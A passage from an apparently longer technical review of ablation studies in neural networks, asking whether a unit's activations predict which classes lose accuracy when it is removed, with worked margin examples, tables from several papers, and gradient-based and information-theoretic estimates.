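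They removed the selective channels in one layer at a time. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most of the pictures with a given emotion and is usually right when it names that emotion. The table gives the result for the layer where removing them did the most harm.

| Pictures | Emotion to recognise | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.56 |
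| IAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| IAPS | Unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| NAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| NAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| NAPS | Unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The score fell by 20 to 80%, mostly in the deeper layers, while removing the same number of random channels changed it very little. Liu and colleagues also multiplied the selective channels' outputs by a factor above 1. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.07, which fits premise 2, that a unit's activity supports the classes that activate it. But they chose the best of about 50 factors for each layer, so luck may explain part of these small gains.

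This experiment is an easy case for predicting which class will be harmed, because there are only two to choose from. The paper also describes splitting the pictures into training and test sets only for the new output layer, so the channels may have been selected partly using the test pictures. Liu and colleagues caution that the channels could be responding to something other than emotion, such as the presence of faces. In that case, lesioning them would still harm emotion recognition, but the name "emotion unit" would mislead anyone who used it to predict damage on a different task.

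*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tested an audio transformer with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. The researchers calculated how often each neuron was active on each class's recordings and picked out neurons that were active mainly on a few classes. They then removed neurons that two classes shared.

On recordings of actors, 22 of the network's neurons (0.06%) were specific to both angry and happy speech. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed it only slightly for the others. Removing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

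The result for music was different. The intact network had classified every classical and jazz recording correctly, and 26 neurons were specific to both genres. The paper reports that removing these neurons did not reduce accuracy on classical or jazz and improved it on country and pop. The researchers suggest that the network had made some of its errors because it relied too heavily on these neurons.

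The margin formula suggests a more detailed explanation, though nobody has checked it. Classical and jazz may have had margins wide enough that the lesion didn't change the answers. On some country and pop recordings, the same neurons may have raised the score of a wrong genre, so removing them would have corrected the answer. The collection has only 1,000 recordings in ten genres, so the gains may amount to a few recordings. Still, predicting harm to the two classes with the most activity would have worked for speech but not for music.

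### Why groups may be easier to predict than single units

No experiment has measured the correlation between activation and damage in the same network after removing one unit, then ten, then hundreds. The 38% success rate for naming the class most harmed by removing a single unit can't be compared directly with a correlation over 1,000 classes. The idea that damage is easier to predict for groups than for single units is therefore a conjecture, though there are several reasons to expect it.

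Removing a group of similar units can do more damage than removing one, and a drop of 50 points is much easier to distinguish from chance variation than a drop of 5. Similar units can also do the same work, so the damage may appear only when all of them are removed.

Averaging may help too. If $N$ units feed directly into the class scores, removing them lowers the lead of class $c$ over a rival $j$ by

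$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_{c,i} - w_{j,i})\,h_i \approx N\,h\,\bar v ,$$

where the approximation holds if all the units have about the same activation $h$ on class $c$, and $\bar v$ is the average of their weight differences. A forecaster who sees only activations does not know these differences. Suppose that they average 0.5 and vary from class to class with a standard deviation of 0.4. For a single unit, the unknown weight then matters a great deal. For 100 units whose weights vary independently, the standard deviation of $\bar v$ is only $0.4/\sqrt{100} = 0.04$, and the change in the lead depends almost entirely on the activation.

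Training tends to give similar units similar weights, so real weights are unlikely to vary independently, and averaging would help less than in this example. Averaging also doesn't even out the margins, which differ between classes no matter how many units one removes.

Prince and colleagues offer their own partial explanation. In a network with ReLUs, only positive activations pass from one layer to the next, so they suggest that different kinds of pictures take partly separate routes through the units that respond to them. As evidence, they report that silencing the face units in the first five layers reduced activation in the sixth much more for faces than for other pictures.

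The ReLU cannot explain why groups and single units differ, because the single units in the earlier lesion experiments also had ReLUs. Removing face units from fc6 alone gave just as strong a correlation, so a lesion's effects can be predictable even if it doesn't cut the whole route.

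## Active and selective units whose removal does not do the expected harm

When Prince and colleagues removed a group of face or scene units, the classes that activated the group most tended to lose the most accuracy. Other researchers have found units that respond strongly to something but seem dispensable. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* that no single measure, whether activation, selectivity or the damage from removal, is enough to establish a unit's importance.

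### One map in three colourings

Meyes and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on three ten-class greyscale image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The network has three convolutional layers of 64 channels and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. Its accuracy was 99.0% on the digits, 95.3% on the characters and 91.2% on the clothing.

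They ran 9,984 test images through each network and used a program called UMAP to draw a map with one dot per neuron. Dots lie close together if the neurons' activations rise and fall on the same images. The researchers then coloured the map in three ways for a given class, such as trousers:

- by activation, meaning how active each neuron was on one example image of trousers, scaled within its layer
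- by "activational selectivity", which is the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, with colour only for neurons that prefer trousers to every other class
- by "ablation effect selectivity", which measures how far the effect of removing a unit is concentrated on one class.

The last of these uses the same formula as the selectivity index, with changes in accuracy instead of activations:

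$$\text{AES} = \frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{else}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{else}}} .$$

$\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in accuracy on any class, and $\Delta_{\text{else}}$ is the average change on the other nine. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 6 points on trousers and by an average of 2 points on the other classes, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Red dots marked units whose removal lowered accuracy, and blue dots marked units whose removal raised it.

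The three colourings picked out different clusters of neurons. Meyes and colleagues infer that the neurons most selective for a class are not necessarily the most active on it, and that neither property identifies the neurons whose removal affects the class. However, a comparison of only two classes in the clothing network suggests a link between selectivity and the effect of removal. More than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for pullovers, and almost three times as many affected trousers most when removed as affected pullovers most.

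The maps are weak evidence that activations fail to predict damage. The researchers compared them by eye and did not report a unit-by-unit correlation between activation on a class and the loss of accuracy on it. They also took the activations from a single image but measured the damage on all of the roughly 1,000 test images in the class. In the Japanese collection, images of the same class can look very different, so one image may represent its class poorly.

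Some of the mismatch comes from how the maps are coloured. A neuron that is very active on trousers but slightly more active on pullovers is bright on the activation map and grey on the selectivity map. The damage score also doesn't measure how large the damage is. If removing a unit causes one more error on trousers and none on the other classes, the score is 1. If it causes 500 more errors on trousers and 100 more on each of the other classes, the score is only 400/600, or 0.67. Removing even a tenth of a layer barely changed accuracy in these networks, so many single-unit scores probably depend on a few images.

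The number of dots causes a further problem. Each map has 17,280 of them, which matches a count of every position in every channel after pooling, plus the fully connected neurons:

$$14^2 \cdot 64 + 7^2 \cdot 64 + 3^2 \cdot 64 + 2 \cdot 512 = 17{,}280 .$$

By this count, 12,544 dots, or 73%, belong to the first convolutional layer. A lesion removes a whole channel, so all of that channel's dots get the same damage colour, although their activations differ by position. The two maps would therefore look different even if a channel's average activation predicted its damage perfectly.

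Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, add that a map of the whole network can hide a pattern that exists within each layer, because layers differ in their units' typical activation and selectivity. In four larger networks, they grouped each layer's units by selectivity for a class and by average activation. Removing the groups that were both highly selective and highly active did the most harm. In AlexNet and VGG-16, removing selective but less active units did little harm.

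Meyes and colleagues also removed random halves of layers, and the results suggest that harm depends partly on a class's margin, which a unit's activations don't show. Removing one such half from the first layer of the Japanese-character network lowered accuracy by 30.9 points for one class and only 0.4 for another. Classes on which the intact network made more errors tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.60 for the characters, 0.48 for clothing and 0.26 for digits. With only ten classes per network, none of these correlations is statistically significant, but all are positive, as one would expect if classes with narrow margins are easier to harm.

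### Two duplicate units

A unit can support a class without being necessary to it, because other units may support the class too. Suppose a network scores class A 8 points above the strongest rival on every image of A. Units 1, 2 and 3 each have an activation of 10 on these images and are inactive on every other class. Units 1 and 2 each have an outgoing weight of 0.5 to A and 0 to the other classes, so each adds 5 points to A's lead. Unit 3 has a weight of 0.5 to every class, so it adds nothing to the lead.

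| Units removed | Margin of class A | Accuracy drop on class A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – |
| Unit 1 | 3 | 0 points |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 0 points |
| Unit 3 | 8 | 0 points |
| Units 1 and 2 | −2 | 100 points |

The three units have the same top images, the same class means and a selectivity index of 1. Removing any one of them changes no answer, but removing units 1 and 2 together destroys accuracy on class A. If removing a unit has no effect on accuracy, the network did not need that unit but may still have used it. Here the network used units 1 and 2 on every image of A, and only unit 3 made no difference. Removing units one at a time is enough to show this in the margins, since removing unit 1 lowers the margin by 5 points and removing unit 3 leaves it unchanged.

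If each of several copies adds $s$ points to a lead of $m$, removing $k$ of them changes the answer only if $ks > m$. Someone who predicted from the activations that removing unit 1 would harm class A would be wrong, but they would be right about removing both copies.

Researchers often test for redundancy by comparing the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages:

$$d_{12} - (d_1 + d_2) = 100 - (0 + 0) = 100 \text{ points} .$$

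The effects on the margin add up here, since 5 + 5 = 10. The joint effect on accuracy is larger than the sum of the separate effects because accuracy does not change until the margin reaches zero. A joint effect larger than the sum therefore does not prove that one unit contributes more when the other is missing.

Two units can be redundant even if they respond to different things. One might respond to beds and the other to pillows, but if nearly every bedroom has both, either unit may be enough for the network to recognise a bedroom. Their activations on bedrooms would not show whether the network needs both units.

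A small test set can also make a unit look unnecessary. If removing the unit causes no new errors on 200 test images, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.5%.

### Pairs of neurons in a small network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed neurons one at a time and in pairs from a very small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its first hidden layer has 20 neurons, and the intact network classified 94.6% of the test images correctly. The effect of removing a single neuron varied widely.

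| Neuron removed | Overall accuracy drop | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | losses mainly on some forms of 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 points | by far the largest loss is on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | little effect |

When the researchers removed neurons 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, although it had classified those same images correctly after either neuron was removed alone. Removing neuron 19 alone had mainly harmed ones, which gave little reason to expect such a large effect on sixes. Neurons 4 and 16 were the pair whose joint removal most exceeded the summed damage of removing each alone.

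Removing two neurons together can also raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Removing neuron 5 raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 points and removing neuron 10 raised it by 0.45, a total of 3.59, but removing both raised it by 5.16. This is consistent with the margin account if both neurons had been adding to the score of a wrong digit and some fives became correct only when both contributions were removed.

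The study describes only three of the 190 possible pairs in detail, so it doesn't show how common strong redundancy is. It also doesn't compare the damage from removal with the neurons' activations on each digit. A layer of 20 neurons is an unusual case, because each neuron usually matters more than it would in a larger network.

Meyes and colleagues also lesioned a VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, by removing groups of filters with similar weights. In one of the later layers, removing 25% of the filters did hardly more harm than removing 10%. The researchers suggest that other filters or layers contain the same features. But the network uses batch normalisation, so setting the filters' weights and biases to zero may not have silenced the channels.

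### The sentiment neuron

In a well-known example of a selective neuron, Radford and colleagues trained a language model on Amazon product reviews and found a neuron whose activation strongly indicated whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much a classifier needs this "sentiment neuron". They trained a logistic regression to label reviews as positive or negative from the activations of all the model's neurons, all except the sentiment neuron, or the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on four collections of reviews.

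| Neurons available | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

A classifier using only the sentiment neuron was almost as good as one using the whole set of neurons, yet removing that neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points and slightly raised it on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most did better than the classifier using only the sentiment neuron. The rest of the model therefore contains a great deal of information about sentiment.

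The researchers trained a new classifier after each deletion, and it could give more weight to other neurons, so this was not strictly a lesion. The sentiment neuron had an exceptionally large weight in the classifier trained on all the neurons, so setting its activation to zero without retraining might well have done much more harm. Hayne and colleagues cite the result as an ablation with a negligible effect on performance, but it does not show whether the original classifier relied on the neuron.

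### Compensation by later layers

Duplicate units do the same work before and after a lesion. A later unit may also change its output when an earlier one disappears, without any retraining, because its input has changed. Suppose an early unit has an activation $u = 10$ on class A and adds 5 points to A's lead by one route. A later unit receives a negative weight from it and outputs

$$v = \max(0,\; 8 - u) .$$

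In the intact network, the later unit $v$ is zero on class A. Setting $u$ to zero raises $v$ to 8. If $v$ has a weight of 0.5 to A, it now adds 4 points, so A's lead falls by 1 point instead of 5.

Activations from the intact network would not reveal this backup, because the later unit is inactive on every image of A. Removing the later unit alone would not affect A either, since that unit contributes to A only after the early unit is removed.

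Researchers have studied such compensation, which they call self-repair, mostly in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, a component that moves information between words, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined single attention heads, the parallel parts of such a layer, on a broad range of text. Compensation occurred in several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and it varied in extent from head to head.

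Apparent repair after a unit is removed may be the end of an opposing effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that a later component can already counteract an earlier one in the intact model. In the example above, a later unit might subtract 4 points from A's lead whenever the early unit is active, leaving the early unit a net contribution of 1 point. Removing the early unit also stops the opposition, so A's lead falls by only 1 point even though nothing has taken over the unit's work. Under either mechanism, multiplying the early unit's activation by its direct weight to A predicts a loss of 5 points, but the lesion lowers A's lead by only 1.

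Evidence of compensation in vision models is recent and concerns components much larger than units. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed whole blocks of layers, singly, in pairs and in groups, from a vision model that combines two newer designs. As a control, it replaced the removal with a disturbance of the same size that was unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content and not just on the size of the disturbance. No comparable measurement seems to exist for single channels of a convolutional classifier, so it is unclear how many of the weak single-unit effects in AlexNet or VGG-16 come from compensation and how many from redundancy.

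### Neurons that matter only together

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They chose five neurons in one of its last layers whose activations best predicted whether an answer would be correct. These neurons had no effect one at a time but some effect together.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on all 200 questions | Accuracy on questions that ask to identify an object |
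|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| The single most notable neuron | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| All five | 52.5% | 91.7% |
| Five random neurons | 54.5% | 100.0% |

Removing each of the other four neurons alone made no difference to accuracy either. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but the pattern depends on very few answers, since a 2-point fall on 200 questions is a net loss of four correct answers. Mann and colleagues also write that removing the five neurons in any of six layers, including this one, changed accuracy by less than 1 point, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

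Two other models of this kind tolerated the removal of far more neurons. PaliGemma lost 1 point when the researchers removed 1,000 of the 2,048 neurons in a layer, and Qwen2-VL gained 2 points when they removed 2,000 of 3,584. Each test used 100 questions, so these changes amount to one or two answers. The results suggest that in some large models, a prediction that removing a single neuron will do harm would nearly always be wrong. But the researchers chose the five LLaVA neurons for predicting correct answers, not for responding to a class, so the experiment does not test whether activations can show which class a removal will harm.

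### Aircraft features that changed no prediction

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) gives a clearer example of a component that a network uses but does not need. The network, a newer convolutional design called ConvNeXt-Tiny, identified 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. A sparse autoencoder re-expressed the 768 channels of its last stage as 8,192 features. Sharma picked eight features whose image patches showed recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For three of them, the top 50 image patches all came from a single aircraft family.

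Sharma then set each feature to zero on the 50 patches where it was most active. Removing it should do the most harm there if activation is a good guide to harm. For comparison, he blurred the image around the patch where the feature was most active. The table gives averages over the eight features.

| Change | Fall in margin | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero everywhere in the image | 0.113 | 0% |
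| Random feature set to zero everywhere | 0.001 | 0% |
| Blurring the region around the active patch | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random region of the same size | 1.106 | 4.5% |

The aircraft part that activated a feature often mattered to the answer, but setting that feature alone to zero never changed the answer. It did lower the margin slightly, so the network was using the feature. The largest fall, 0.352, came from a feature that responded to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747. Even this fall changed none of the 50 predictions, so accuracy alone would not have shown the effect.

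Compensation in later layers is unlikely to explain the result, because the network does little processing between the last stage and the class scores. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft is spread over several features and positions, so removing one feature leaves most of it intact, whereas blurring a region removes all the evidence there at once. The comparison with random features provides limited evidence, because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given image, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

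The eight features are a small, hand-picked sample from one network, and they are not units. A channel of the last stage could contribute to many of the 8,192 features, so removing it could do more harm than removing any one feature. The study still shows that removing a feature with clear pictures and near-perfect class selectivity can cause no loss of accuracy, even on the images that activate it most.

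### Neurons that respond to noise

In the cases so far, a selective component probably contributed to the output, but other components made it dispensable. A component can also respond selectively to something that affects the output through other parts of the model. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied SARMAE, a transformer that reconstructs the hidden parts of radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes the reconstruction worse. They found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle even when most of the image was hidden.

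They did not test these neurons with a lesion. They ran the same scene through the network with and without speckle, and then repeated the run with speckle while giving chosen neurons the activations they had had on the clean image. If $r_{\text{clean}}$, $r_{\text{noisy}}$ and $r_{\text{restored}}$ are the correlations between the reconstruction and the true scene in the three runs, the recovery is

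$$\frac{r_{\text{restored}} - r_{\text{noisy}}}{r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{noisy}}} .$$

A recovery of 100% means that restoring the neurons undid all the damage from the noise. Restoring the 36 speckle-selective neurons gave −2.5%, so the reconstruction became slightly worse. Restoring 64 other neurons, all in the first of the network's 12 blocks, gave 44.1%. When Singh and Krishna restored those 64 but held the 36 selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained, so the improvement hardly depended on the selective neurons returning to normal.

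The two sets differ in size and position, and the researchers had chosen the 64 because a calculation on other scenes indicated that changing them would improve the reconstruction. A fairer comparison used equal numbers of neurons from the later blocks. Neurons chosen by their estimated effect on the reconstruction recovered 18.8%, and those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

The result shows that restoring the selective neurons does not repair the reconstruction, but removing them could still harm the network's performance. Singh and Krishna did perform a mean lesion on the other 64 neurons, using clean images. It lowered the correlation by 0.042, while lesions of six comparable sets changed it by less than 0.002, so these 64 neurons were important even without any noise to correct.

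The importance of these 64 neurons did not clearly carry over to another task. When Singh and Krishna used the same network to classify types of land cover, restoring the 64 neurons brought no measurable improvement, although restoring all the neurons in the first block recovered about 22% of the performance lost to speckle. The part of the network containing the 64 neurons was the same in both tasks, so their activations on any given input would be the same too, but the rest of the system used them differently.

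## Ways to predict the harmed classes, and how to test them

A forecast from activations alone leaves out how the rest of the network uses the unit. With access to the whole network, researchers can estimate this from gradients, which takes much less compute than removing each unit in turn.

### The first-order estimate

Take an image with margin $m$ on which a unit has activation $h$. The gradient $\partial m / \partial h$ is the rate at which the margin changes when the activation changes slightly. If this rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, a zero lesion would change the margin by

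$$\Delta m \approx -h\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h} .$$

This is a first-order estimate because it treats the margin as a linear function of the activation. For a channel, the estimate is the sum of each value in the map times its own gradient. For a mean lesion, $h - a$ replaces $h$, where $a$ is the mean activation. Averaging the estimate over a class's images gives the expected change in that class's margin.

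The estimate is exact if the unit feeds directly into the class scores. The gradient of class $c$'s lead over a rival $j$ is then $w_c - w_j$ at every activation level, so the estimated change is $-(w_c - w_j)h$, which matches the exact formula for a zero lesion.

Even an exact average can point to the wrong class. In the four-class example, the averages would put A first, as the activations did, although only B loses accuracy. A forecaster should therefore apply the estimate to each image and count how many correct answers the lesion would cost. For a class with $n$ images, the predicted accuracy drop is

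$$\hat d = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\#\{m > 0\} - \#\Big\{m - h\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h} > 0\Big\}\Big] ,$$

where # stands for the number of images that meet the condition. This version considers only the strongest rival. A more careful one repeats the calculation for the next few rivals.

The first-order estimate saves time because one forward and one backward pass per image give the gradients for all units. Lesioning 512 units one by one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes 25.6 million forward passes, while the estimate takes 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes. For a single unit, the estimate saves no time and running the lesion is simpler.

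### When the estimate fails

A lesion is a large change, and the gradient describes only a small one. The exact fall in the margin is

$$m(h) - m(0) = \int_0^h m'(t)\,dt ,$$

which equals $h$ times the average gradient between zero and $h$. The estimate uses the gradient at $h$ instead.

The gradient can miss damage completely. Suppose $h$ is the unit's activation, and a later unit outputs $\max(0,\, 4 - h)$ and contributes to class A's score with a weight of −1. At $h = 10$ the later unit outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if $h$ falls to 9.9, so the gradient along this route is zero. But if a lesion sets $h$ to 0, the later unit outputs 4 and A's lead shrinks by 4 points. Researchers call this saturation, because increasing $h$ beyond 4 makes no difference.

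The estimate can also be too high. In the earlier example of compensation, a later unit restored 4 of the 5 points that the lesion took from A's lead. That unit stays inactive for small changes too, so the estimated loss is 5 points when the true loss is 1.

Averaging the gradient over several levels of activation would fix both errors, but for one unit this takes more passes than the lesion. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) proposes a compromise called conductance. The method brightens the image in small steps from black to normal. At each step it multiplies each unit's gradient by the change in that unit's activation, then it adds up the products for each unit. This covers all units at once, but they all change together, whereas a lesion changes one unit and leaves the others in its layer unchanged.

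### The estimate compared with real lesions

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested several measures by removing filters from GoogLeNet. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters that ranked highest on a measure, removed them one at a time and recorded how much the score of the network's top answer fell. The table gives the correlation between each measure and this drop.

| Measure | Correlation with the fall in score |
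|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence (average gradient as the image brightens) | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours activation times gradient, because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient in one large step. That is a problem when judging what a filter contributes in general, but here the goal is to predict the effect of this kind of removal.

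The 0.07 for activation is compatible with the correlation of −0.57 that Prince and colleagues found between activation and accuracy change for groups of units. They compared different classes for the same group, while the GoogLeNet test compared different filters on the same image. Filters differ in their typical activation for reasons unrelated to importance. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This rescaling also preserves the product $h\,\partial m/\partial h$ and the order of the classes by the unit's activation. Predicting which classes the unit's removal will harm requires only that order from the activations.

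The 0.92 figure concerns the score of one answer, so it falls short of predicting which classes will be harmed. If removing a unit lowers the scores of that answer and all its rivals equally, the margin is unchanged. The researchers also did not total the results by class. When they removed filters cumulatively, in order of conductance, it took an average of 3.7 filters to change the network's answer to an image. An accurately predicted fall in score will therefore often leave the answer unchanged, so predicting harm also requires comparing the fall with the margin.

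### Information that the other units lack

Redundancy is one reason why an active unit can be dispensable. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure it directly. Their measure uses mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. If $X_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $X_{-i}$ the activations of all other units in its layer and $Y$ the correct class, the unit's *vulnerability* is

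$$v_i = \frac{I(X_i; Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X; Y)} .$$

The numerator is the information about the class that unit $i$ adds to what all the other units provide, and the denominator is the information about the class in the whole layer. If three units are exact copies of each other, each has a vulnerability of zero. If only one unit carries any information about the class, its vulnerability is 1.

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten networks, each with three hidden layers of five neurons, on handwritten digits. They set each of the 150 hidden neurons to zero in turn and measured the drop in overall test accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation of this drop with vulnerability and with simpler measures.

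| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Spread of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Activation times gradient of the loss | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Only vulnerability had a statistically significant correlation in all three layers. The last row did poorly compared with the 0.92 in GoogLeNet, but the two tests differ in important ways. Gutknecht and colleagues used the training loss, whose gradient is close to zero whenever the network gives the right answer a high probability, and their networks classified 99.9% of the training images correctly. They also averaged absolute values, so the score doesn't distinguish neurons that help from neurons that hurt. Their neurons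 mostly output values near the ends of their range, so setting one to zero is a large change. A signed first-order estimate of the margin might have done better.

Vulnerability predicts how much overall accuracy falls, but the study has no results for individual classes. One could calculate a separate vulnerability for each class by replacing $Y$ with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the digit is a 7, but nobody seems to have tested this.

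One obstacle to using the measure in a large classifier is that it describes the loss for a decoder that makes the best use of the remaining units, whereas the later layers keep their old weights after a lesion. Gutknecht and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate after a lesion, which rises with $v_i$, but the actual error rate can be much higher. For example, if the later layers use only the first of three identical units, removing that unit ruins the network's accuracy even though the unit's vulnerability is zero.

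The other obstacle is layer size. Five neurons that each take one of eight values have 32,768 possible patterns, so many of the 60,000 training images share a pattern. In a layer of 256 units, nearly every image has a unique pattern, even when unit $i$ is left out. The other 255 units are then enough to identify the image and therefore its class, so every unit's vulnerability is about zero. Gutknecht and colleagues found this in convolutional layers with up to 2,048 values, in a second network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces.

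Weight size is much easier to calculate but seems unreliable in larger networks too. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) examined a LeNet, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 and found that groups of low-weight neurons can be critical. The study leaves removing single units and using proper chance baselines to future work.

### Rankings for a given class

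Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, start from a class and rank the units by how consistently they respond to it. For each image, they treat the numbers in a unit's map as the strengths of links between points. They add the links from the strongest to the weakest and note the step at which the first closed loop with a hole in it appears. If the unit picks up a feature common to all partridges, this step should be similar for every photograph of a partridge. The researchers measure the consistency by the entropy of the steps,

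$$H = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x) ,$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of images on which the hole appears at step $x$. A low entropy means a stable pattern, provided that the unit responds to enough of the images.

To test a ranking, Zhao and Zhang removed all 512 units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 and restored them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. For the class they examined, the network's accuracy peaked with 18 units restored and was higher than with all 512. The top of the ranking was also stable. Once each sample had 100 images, the ten highest-ranked units matched across samples more than 90% of the time.

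This predicts which units are enough to recognize a class, not which classes a given unit's removal will harm. Ranking the units for every class would show where a given unit comes near the top, but a high rank would not establish that removing the unit harms the class, since even classes that no single lesion harms have a top-ranked unit. Zhao and Zhang also tested growing sets of units, not the removal of one. The entropy does not account for the outgoing weights either.

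Linear probes have a similar weakness. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a class from the activations of some units. Hayne and colleagues found that probes did well with units that respond more strongly to a class than to the others, and also with units that respond less strongly to it. Removing the second kind had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class, so a probe's success is a poor guide to the damage.

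*Neuron Shapley* (2020) accounts for redundancy by removing a network's units in many random orders and averaging how much performance changes when each is removed. In an Inception-v3 with 17,216 filters, removing the ten highest-ranked filters lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. The method could also measure performance as accuracy on one class. But it requires a great many removals, and its values do not predict the effect of removing one unit alone. In the earlier example of two duplicate units, each is removed last in half of the orders and so gets a value of 50 points, although removing either one alone does no harm.

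### Changing one unit and generating a new image

In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) measure how single units affect class probabilities without removing them. They study the 2,048 units from which a ResNet-50 calculates its class scores. A linear regression converts these units' activations into the input of an image generator. They change one unit's activation, generate the corresponding image, feed it to the ResNet-50 and record how the probability of the original class changes.

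They did this for 100 generated pictures of each of five dog breeds. They counted a unit as relevant to a breed if the probability changed by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to one breed and a few to several, but none were relevant to the Border Collie.

Of the measures so far, this one comes closest to identifying the affected classes, but it doesn't measure the effect of a lesion. The new picture can alter every unit in the network, while a lesion alters one unit and leaves the picture unchanged. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.84 also doesn't reduce accuracy. Wehrheim and colleagues note that the method doesn't yet work on real photographs. It is also unnecessary for predicting the effects of removing these particular units, because they feed directly into the class scores and the first-order estimate is exact. The generated pictures might be more useful for showing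 viewers what a unit responds to. Viewers could learn more from a series in which a dog's snout grows longer as one unit's activation rises than from nine photographs of dogs.

For units in earlier layers, we can at least measure how a lesion affects the next layer. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, set one unit to zero and record which units in the next layer become less active. They found that a unit can depend strongly on another even when their top images have nothing in common, so they keep a link only if the two units also share top images. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it drops some of the routes by which a lesion does harm, which a forecast would need. The method also ignores later units that become more active, such as the backup unit in the example of compensation.

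### A fair test of visual inspection

Nobody seems to have measured how well people can name the harmed classes from pictures, though the experiment would not be hard to run. Viewers in the studies by Zimmermann and colleagues and others answered questions about activation, and Zhou and colleagues' success rate of 38 to 39% came from a statistical classifier trained on other lesions.

The researchers would draw perhaps 100 units at random from a layer, because a result from units chosen for their clear pictures would hold only for such units. The pictures should come from the training images, so that no viewer sees a photograph on which the researchers later measure the damage. Each viewer would look at a unit's pictures and name five classes from the full list, or answer that no class will lose much accuracy. The researchers would collect all the answers before setting each unit's activation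 to zero and measuring how much accuracy every class loses. They could repeat the measurement with a mean lesion.

The simplest score is the number of hits, meaning named classes that are among the five most damaged. It treats a near miss as a complete failure. A second score avoids this by comparing the damage on the named classes $G$ with the damage on the worst classes $W$:

$$\text{share of damage found} = \frac{\sum_{k \in G} d_k}{\sum_{k \in W} d_k} .$$

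Predicting "bedroom" as the class most harmed by removing the bed unit would score 15/23, or 0.65, which is the drop on bedrooms divided by the drop on youth hostels, the class actually harmed most. Removing some units harms no class, which would make the denominator close to zero, so it is better to sum the numerators and denominators over all units before dividing.

A score means little without something to compare it with. At least four baselines seem necessary:

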